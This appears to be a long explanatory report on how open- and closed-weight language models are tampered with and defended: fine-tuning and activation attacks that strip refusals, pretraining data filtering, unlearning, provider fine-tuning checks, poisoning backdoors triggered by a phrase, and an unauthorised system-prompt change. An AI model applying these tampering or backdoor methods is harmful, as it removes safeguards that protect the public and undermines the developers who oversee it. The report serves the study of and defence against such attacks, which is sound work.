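If a model refuses whenever one of its activations is above 1, and the virus request gives 1.2, a shift of 0.5 would lower the activation to 0.7 and the model would answer. Training might raise the activation to 1.6, and the same shift would then leave it at 1.1, so the model would still refuse. A bigger shift could prevent the refusal, as could changing the weights so that they no longer produce 1.6. ReFAT, a related method, trains the model against one particular change, the removal of the activations associated with refusing.

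Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge behind an answer. RepNoise, for example, trains a model until its activations on harmful text look like random noise in every layer, so later layers receive little usable information. TAR's knowledge version starts similarly, by steering activations on dangerous text towards random vectors, then trains against simulated attacks to make the change last. Results for RMU and LLMU suggest that without such training, unlearning often hides knowledge that a little fine-tuning can recover.

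### A search for the strongest attack

Each team had tested its defence against attacks it chose itself. TamperBench, from Hossain and colleagues, applies the same nine forms of tampering to every model. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data and one changes its activations. For each form of tampering on each model, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

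That result counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. The limit excludes cases like Qwen3-8B, whose score fell from 59% to 18% when the search optimised only for harmfulness.

A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. For all 21 open-weight models, at least one form of tampering produced a score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning, which is fine-tuning on harmful examples written like jailbreaks, produced the highest score for 14 of the models.

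Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had defended and released. They used TAR, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, ReFAT and CRL, an extension of circuit breakers. The undefended model reached 0.88 and the CRL version 0.87, where lower is better. TAR did best, at about 0.76, but its MMLU-Pro score before any tampering was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

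Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD (which, like SEAM, tries to make harmful training degrade the model) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet harmfulness remained at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

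Some of these methods were never meant to withstand so much. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, the defences did better, particularly after a search for good defence settings:

| Defence, weakened attack | Harmfulness without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| A version of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

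Against the full-strength attack, the same defended models all scored at least 0.82. The released CRL model also held up somewhat better than the undefended one after harmless fine-tuning, with an average of 0.26 compared with 0.35. A developer who wants to protect careful users from accidents therefore has some reason to add a defence.

TamperBench didn't test SEAM, and it measures whether a model will answer, so it is a poor test of methods meant to remove knowledge. Most of the models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The two larger models were no more resistant to tampering. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, worse than the 0.83 of the 8-billion-weight version.

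### Why independent tests find less resistance

Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. They find that in tests by other researchers, the best methods last only several hundred training steps, and ordinary refusal training and unlearning fail within dozens.

Part of this gap arises because some results count training steps and others count examples. One step can process many examples, so 300 steps with 32 examples each would use 9,600. A defence that survives "thousands of examples" and one that survives "several hundred steps" may therefore be equally strong. Wang and colleagues' standard attack on SEAM uses 1,000 examples over 250 steps, while one of the attacks from the TAR paper uses 64,000 examples over 1,000 steps. Either number alone is a poor measure of resistance.

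The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the original software to repeat three of the paper's attacks on the released TAR model. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training data. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised biology accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest accuracy for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

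The original figures fell within the range of the five new runs, so they were not wrong. But an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result. If each run has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). An average can also hide a successful attack. TAR's biology accuracy averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks, but 25 failures at 34% and one success at 65% would give the same average. Tamirisa and colleagues did report that TAR was less robust to lighter forms of fine-tuning such as LoRA.

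RepNoise was just as sensitive. Its original tests had no randomness because the software always presented the data in the same order. When the order was shuffled, the worst of five runs at the two stronger attack settings left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. Both defences also did worse when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training software with a widely used standard package.

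Some attacks on TAR had failed because the defence made the gradients enormous in the first few steps, and the resulting changes to the weights probably broke the model. Attacks that avoided this early instability succeeded consistently, so TAR had made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

Changing the question format and grading method also changed the result. An early TAR model scored about 25% in biology on the original test, which used bare questions. It scored above 45% when the questions used Llama's chat format and people or GPT-4o graded its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues then released a second version, trained on corrected data, which no longer had this problem but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish.

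The second version had other side effects that the original tests had missed:

| | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |

One defence against tampering made the model less truthful and, outside biology, more willing to answer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suspect that the new training partly overwrote the model's earlier refusal training. But another defence, SEAM, left Llama-2-7B's TruthfulQA score almost unchanged, at 30.7% compared with 30.1% without it.

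The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Its acknowledgements thank Qi and several of his co-authors for discussions.

Random variation can still decide which defence looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), published in November, compares a new defence called BECON with RepNoise. Its main results for open weights came from one random seed, and under two attack settings RepNoise had come out ahead. The researchers reran those two settings with three seeds. These are the harmfulness scores for the longer attack, where lower is better:

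| Random seed | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| Second | 44.4 | 24.6 |
| Third | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| Average | 32.3 | 25.6 |

RepNoise beat BECON only with the first seed. In the other setting, the averages were almost equal, at 32.7 for RepNoise and 33.4 for BECON, but RepNoise ranged from 9.6 to 46.2 while BECON stayed between 32.9 and 34.3. A developer who releases a model can't control which seed an attacker uses, so BECON's consistency has some value even where its average is no better. However, these are the BECON team's own tests, and the history of TAR and RepNoise is a reason to wait for independent ones.

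### Tampering that involves no training

TAR practises against fine-tuning, and SEAM's damage happens only when someone fine-tunes the model on harmful data. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both against tampering that skips fine-tuning altogether. The more effective of their two attacks removes the internal signal that goes with refusing. These are the percentages of harmful requests that versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered:

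| | BeaverTails: before | After | AdvBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 85 | 5 | 97 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 0 | 96 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 4 | 62 |

SEAM offered almost no protection. The model still had the harmful knowledge from pretraining, and because nobody was training it, the opposed gradients had no effect. TAR gave more protection on these two sets of requests. On a third, HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues report TAR's rate as 33% in one table and 77% in another, so it is unclear how much TAR protected the model there.

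The figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, which favours the attacker. But when the researchers allowed just one variant, chosen in advance using other requests, the SEAM model still answered 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of those in AdvBench. The researchers also trained both defences themselves, and their training data for SEAM differed from the data Wang and colleagues used, which might have weakened it.

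Their partial remedy is to include this kind of attack in the defence's training, which lowered the attack's success rates by 10% to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), which also tests a model with a self-destructive defence, argues that resisting harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or activations at much lower cost.

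### Is it worth making tampering more expensive?

Supporters of this research can reply that safeguards don't have to be unbreakable. Qi and colleagues compare them to safes. A TL-15 rating means that an expert with common burglary tools can't open the safe within 15 minutes, and people buy such safes knowing that a longer attack would succeed. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise don't try to stop an attacker who could pay a large share of the cost of pretraining, since that person could train a model with no safeguards anyway. Qi and colleagues broke two defences, but they accept that such methods may raise an attacker's costs in some cases.

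The argument is sound, but the costs reported so far are too low for it to matter much. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that raised the price from 20 cents to $30 would make tampering 150 times as expensive, but almost anyone could still afford it. An attacker who had to try 40 combinations of settings, as in TamperBench's search, would spend $1,200 at $30 each. That might deter someone who is merely curious, but it is unlikely to deter a group serious about building a weapon.

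A burglar also has to work on the premises, where someone may interrupt, whereas a person who has downloaded a model can work on it undisturbed for months. Opening one safe doesn't open the others, but once one person has successfully tampered with a model, everyone else can download the altered copy. Only one attacker therefore has to do the work, while the accuracy lost by adding the defence affects every legitimate user.

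Suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the cost of computing time, especially for a specialised subject, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier this is. Removing refusals takes very little data, but teaching a model a new subject takes much more, so leaving dangerous material out of pretraining is the stronger baseline for any defence added later.

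## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining work better?

In most direct comparisons, a model that never learned a dangerous subject resists tampering better than one that learned it and then had a defence added, but it is unclear how much better. In one experiment, filtered models still resisted after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, while in another, 100,000 tokens were enough to undo the filtering. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt.

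### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch to see what a filter could achieve. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but not the parts most relevant to biological weapons. Their full filter has two stages:

1. Software checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on dangerous biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training text. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
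2. A small language model, trained to recognise dangerous biology, reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

The first stage only checks for words on a blocklist, so the whole process added just 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model. In a test, the blocklist caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. The second stage is mainly there to keep the harmless ones from being removed.

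The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-weight model on 550 billion tokens, mostly from English web pages. The strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8% to 9% of documents. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, then used both stages for the last 50 billion, which included more scientific papers.

To measure what the models had learned, the team used the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Tamirisa and colleagues had used for TAR. It turned out to be easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also made a harder version that hides the list of options. Software calculates how probable the model finds each answer on its own and picks the most probable. Guessing scores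 25% on both versions:

| | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General ability (four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance, possibly because models learn tricks for comparing options. Filtering barely changed general ability.

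### Why a gap is harder to undo than a refusal

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about dangerous biology. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout two passes through the papers, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They also report a more than tenfold improvement over circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

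Ten examples can undo a model's refusals because the model already learned the answers in pretraining. If pretraining left out facts about viruses, someone would have to supply them and the model would have to learn them one by one, since a laboratory finding about one virus may reveal little about another. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly.

Fine-tuning can still teach a model the knowledge left out of pretraining. The fine-tuning took about 34 processor-hours (17 hours on two processors), compared with about 15,600 for training the original model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. But they don't know how good an attacker's data would need to be, and an attacker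 might not have to repeat all of that work.

Combining filtering with circuit breakers protected models against some attacks better than either method alone. For instance, changing a filtered model's activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, but less effective when circuit breakers were added.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment in which Anthropic removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the model's advantage over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. The filter caused no significant drop on any test of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology.

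In preliminary tests, the researchers compared six ways of detecting dangerous documents, using examples written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, did best. But when they added it as a second check on real training text, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect the artificial examples differed too much from real documents. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

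### Removing words instead of documents

A long, otherwise harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers replaced each one with a placeholder that the model wasn't trained to predict.

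The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering larger models.

These figures measure how little medicine the models learned, but the differences in how much text it took to teach them were much smaller. To predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Tamirisa's team also tested. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

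### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filter has to find the dangerous text. Another approach lets the model learn from everything, but steers the dangerous knowledge into weights that the developer can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the idea, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer, such as 64 of its 4,096 feed-forward units and one of its 32 attention heads, and treat three kinds of text differently:

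- Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled as safe, software switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text without a clear label changes any of the weights, as in ordinary training.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In one test, Shilov's team trained a model on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish during training, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed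 those weights too.

The researchers also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. It knew less biology than models trained on filtered text that were equally good at other subjects, but it needed about 5% more computation in training to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a model trained with the stricter of two filters and seven times as many as for one treated with RMU. A developer could also keep the complete model for trusted customers and publish only the version without biology.

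*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar method to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The method adds new experts for the dangerous subject, lets dangerous text change only those experts, and blocks ordinary text from using them. The original experts then gradually lose their dangerous knowledge, and the developer can remove the new ones.

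### How much fine-tuning fills the gap?

Developers can also try to use the removed documents to reinforce the model's ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with false information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the training data. This had no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success with the original documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes some of the removed text less probable. When the removed subject was medicine, undoing this suppression in a model of about 1 billion weights took 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as much text for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest.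 The suppressed model predicted general text almost as well as before, but did somewhat worse on biology questions than the model with filtering alone.

The figure for filtering alone is tiny compared with those from the other experiments:

| | Weights | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Predicting biology articles | 85 to 92 million tokens |
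| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Predicting medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Answering questions on dangerous biology | Still resistant at 305 million tokens |

Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. A single step in Shilov's experiment used 260,000 tokens of biology text, more than twice the amount that undid filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that restored each model fastest. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering an exam question usually requires knowing the fact.

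A token count from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning another filtered model would withstand. Comparisons within an experiment are more informative. In these, document filtering took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as post-training defences in one case, about 7 times as much in another and over 10 times as much in a third. Even the largest of these models is small by commercial standards, and none of the experiments shows what happens at the size of a leading open-weight model.

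Some developers already rely on filtering for models that learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's leaves out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had tested how well this safeguard survives tampering.

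### What filtering cannot prevent

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining doesn't stop a model from using it when it is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with Claude's help, each based on the abstract of a paper about dangerous biology. Their filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. Circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question. The researchers note that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model may add little. But it could still help a user who has the paper and doesn't know how to apply it.

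For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. The provider could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then connect it to a specialist database for vetted customers.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general behaviour. Earlier researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such model, with 1.7 billion weights. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suggest that specialised facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to comply with a harmful request or write something offensive.

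Hacking may be hard to filter for a related reason. Some of it depends on specific facts, such as a known flaw in one program, but much of it is ordinary programming skill. A model that can find and repair a security flaw has most of what it needs to exploit one. None of these experiments removed hacking from the training text, so this is an inference. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that researchers haven't established which training content produces which abilities. The sources can be scattered. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

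Filters can also miss dangerous text in other languages. O'Brien's team filtered English text with a list drawn from English-language papers, and such a list would miss most of an article in Chinese or Russian. A commercial model learns from many languages and can often use in one what it learned in another. In Shilov's bilingual test, ordinary filtering lost much of its effect when even a few per cent of the Spanish text slipped through. Stricter filters miss less, but they also remove more useful science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality among the reasons filtering is difficult at commercial scale.

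### Do models confabulate about what they never learned?

A model trained on filtered data can confabulate about the facts that were removed, and Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining suggests that it will unless later training prevents it. A removed fact is like a birthday that never appeared in the training text. Partial filtering could be worse, since a few surviving mentions might make a subject familiar enough that the model guesses.

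The most direct evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained their filtered models to chat and then asked them medical questions that people commonly search for online. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers correct no more than about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Some answers were irrelevant, and some repeated a word endlessly. Others were fluent but false, including one that called dry lips a symptom of conditions such as cancer and heart disease. The researchers didn't count how often the models confabulated and how often they admitted ignorance, and no published experiment on filtering seems to have done so. O'Brien's team tested its models only on choosing among given answers, so those results can't settle the question.

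However, a filtered model can learn to refuse questions about the subject that was removed. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while still answering others. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think that removing every medical token makes the subject easy to recognise, because the model only has to distinguish text it has trained on from text it hasn't. The same models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer who removes several subjects may not be able to set different rules for each.

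Researchers have studied this more closely in unlearning. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods and required models to lose the chosen knowledge, keep the rest, and consistently say they didn't know what had been removed. No method met all three requirements. RMU did best overall, but its models often made things up. One invented a description when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. A model treated with another method produced repeated symbols.

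A model's answer of "I don't know" can be misleading. One method trained models to say "I don't know", and they often did, but they still chose many of the right answers in a multiple-choice test. Other models frequently picked "I don't know" when it was one of the options. When the researchers replaced that option with a remark about the weather in California, the models picked it about as often, so they had been responding to the option's position in the list.

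Gu and colleagues also asked each question a second time, since a refusal is of little use if it disappears when the user repeats the question. Their method, ReVa, takes a model treated with RMU and trains its activations on the removed subject to resemble those that accompany a refusal. ReVa nearly doubled the share of questions the model declined both times, compared with the next best method.

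Which questions an unlearned model gets wrong can also depend on how they are worded. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, removed knowledge of Harry Potter and of American senators, then sorted the answers into correct, plausible but false, and unrelated or incoherent. Rewording some questions to name more closely connected people and things raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69% with one unlearning method, but lowered it from 13% to 4% with another. A tester who tries only one wording of each question could easily mistake a confabulation for proof that the knowledge is gone.

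The damage can also spread to harmless subjects. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a model that repeated the word "here" over and over when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. A user would notice that failure, but might trust a fluent wrong answer and eat a poisonous mushroom.

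## How can a closed-weight model be tampered with, and what protects it?

A closed-weight model can still be tampered with in four ways. Customers can fine-tune it through the provider's own service, outsiders can get harmful text into its training data, employees can change its weights or instructions, and thieves can copy the weights and modify the copy. Once the provider notices the tampering, it can usually undo it, unless the weights were stolen.

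### Checks on customers' fine-tuning

To fine-tune a closed model, a customer supplies the examples and the provider runs the training. The altered weights stay on the provider's computers, so the provider can check the data, control the training and test the result before anyone uses it.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for customers who fine-tune GPT-4 or GPT-4o through its cloud service. Before training, software searches the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if any of this content is above a set severity. After training, software holds simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model. If the model produces harmful content too often, the customer can't deploy it. Customers can't change the thresholds.

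OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company tests a fine-tuned model, including advice on illegal acts, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many responses in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible. A model can therefore pass even if it gives some harmful answers.

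None of the 13 categories covers factual accuracy or readiness to admit ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues made a closed Google model less accurate by fine-tuning it on true but unfamiliar facts. A customer could do the same by accident, and the resulting model could confabulate more yet still pass every check.

Data checks can also fail. Hossain and colleagues note that harmless-looking training data has passed providers' screening and produced harmful models.

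A provider that controls the training can also protect the model by mixing its own safety examples into the customer's data, penalising changes that weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues did, or repairing the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these defences need central control over fine-tuning, so only a provider can enforce them.

It is unclear how much providers use such methods. A newer edition of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains the settings customers can choose, such as the number of passes through the data, but doesn't mention any penalty or safety examples that OpenAI adds. It sets a minimum of ten training examples, which wouldn't stop an attacker, since ten were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023.

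Outsiders can't easily judge how well the checks work, because Microsoft stores only the final verdict on whether each model can be deployed. This protects customers' confidential data but leaves auditors little evidence of how often a dangerous model passes.

### Which models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, according to the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

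- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July, it also shut out organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training.

OpenAI never offered fine-tuning for its current models. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends GPT-5.6 for new work but lists only three sizes of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini for fine-tuning.

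Microsoft announced in May 2026 that it was offering reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, with restricted access. That model dates from August 2025, and OpenAI plans to remove the original version from its own API in December 2026.

In June 2026, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Gemini 2.5 series, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a second-hand account of Google's documentation. Access may be narrower in practice. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because only the 2.5 models appeared as options. The June list predates Gemini 4, so it doesn't show whether Google now lets selected customers fine-tune that model.

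On this evidence, none of the three companies lets the public fine-tune its strongest model. OpenAI doesn't present the closure as a safety measure, but it leaves attackers with fewer and weaker models to fine-tune. It may also push honest customers towards open-weight models, where no provider checks the result.

A provider can also withdraw a fine-tuned model. OpenAI scheduled all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for removal on 23 October 2026. Any remaining version from the ten-example experiment would then stop working.

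Providers usually withdraw models slowly because honest customers depend on them. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months' for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks' for previews. It can act faster if safety requires it. In another forum post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer running a business service on a fine-tuned model asked Google whether that model would stop working when the original model shut down.

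### Poisoned training data

Closed models are trained on public web pages, and anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker could publish one that plants a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, a requirement that would make large models hard to poison. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

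The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each model normally got about 20 tokens of training text per weight, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

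Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to train a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is. If every token had a 1-in-50 chance of appearing, the perplexity would be 50. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

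The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had depended on this share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model, or about 155,000 at the 0.1% share assumed in some earlier research.

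Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the larger amount of clean text they train on. If so, poisoning gets easier as models grow, because an attacker needs the same number of documents but has more places to plant them.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and kept its general ability, so a safety test that didn't include the trigger could miss the backdoor. A company that buys training examples from outside contractors might plant a backdoor in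 its own model without knowing it.

The figure of 250 comes from a narrow pretraining experiment. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, a simple behaviour that does limited harm, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant a backdoor that makes a model bypass its safeguards or write insecure code. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, which every commercial assistant goes through.

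A separate experiment suggests that a backdoor may fade. Researchers trained a partly trained 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The effect gradually weakened over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, in ways they couldn't explain.

The figure may not apply to planted falsehoods either, because a false claim, such as the medical misinformation in Alber and colleagues' study, competes with true statements about the same subject, whereas a rare trigger phrase appears in little other text.

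Getting text into a training set may be harder than writing it. Anthropic argues that access was already the main limit on attackers, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set.

The provider has the advantage of acting after the attacker has committed to the data, so it can inspect that data and then examine the trained model. If someone later discovers a backdoor, the provider of a closed model can block the trigger phrase for every user the same day. A permanent repair takes longer. Restoring last month's version doesn't help if both versions came from the same poisoned pretraining, so the provider may have to retrain the model or go back to a much older one.

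Outsiders can't search a closed model's training text for poisoned documents, or examine its weights and activations for signs of a backdoor.

### Insiders and changed instructions

Providers usually put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Changing this prompt doesn't alter the weights, but unlike a jailbreak, it can affect every user.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's explanation, reported in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said this violated its internal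 policies and core values.

xAI already had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to add further checks on employees, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts so the public could comment on every change. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

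Users noticed Grok's strange answers, and it was back to normal within hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI didn't have to retrain Grok or persuade anyone to install an update. If a provider knows which saved copy of a model's weights is sound, it can similarly undo a change to the weights by restoring that copy, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

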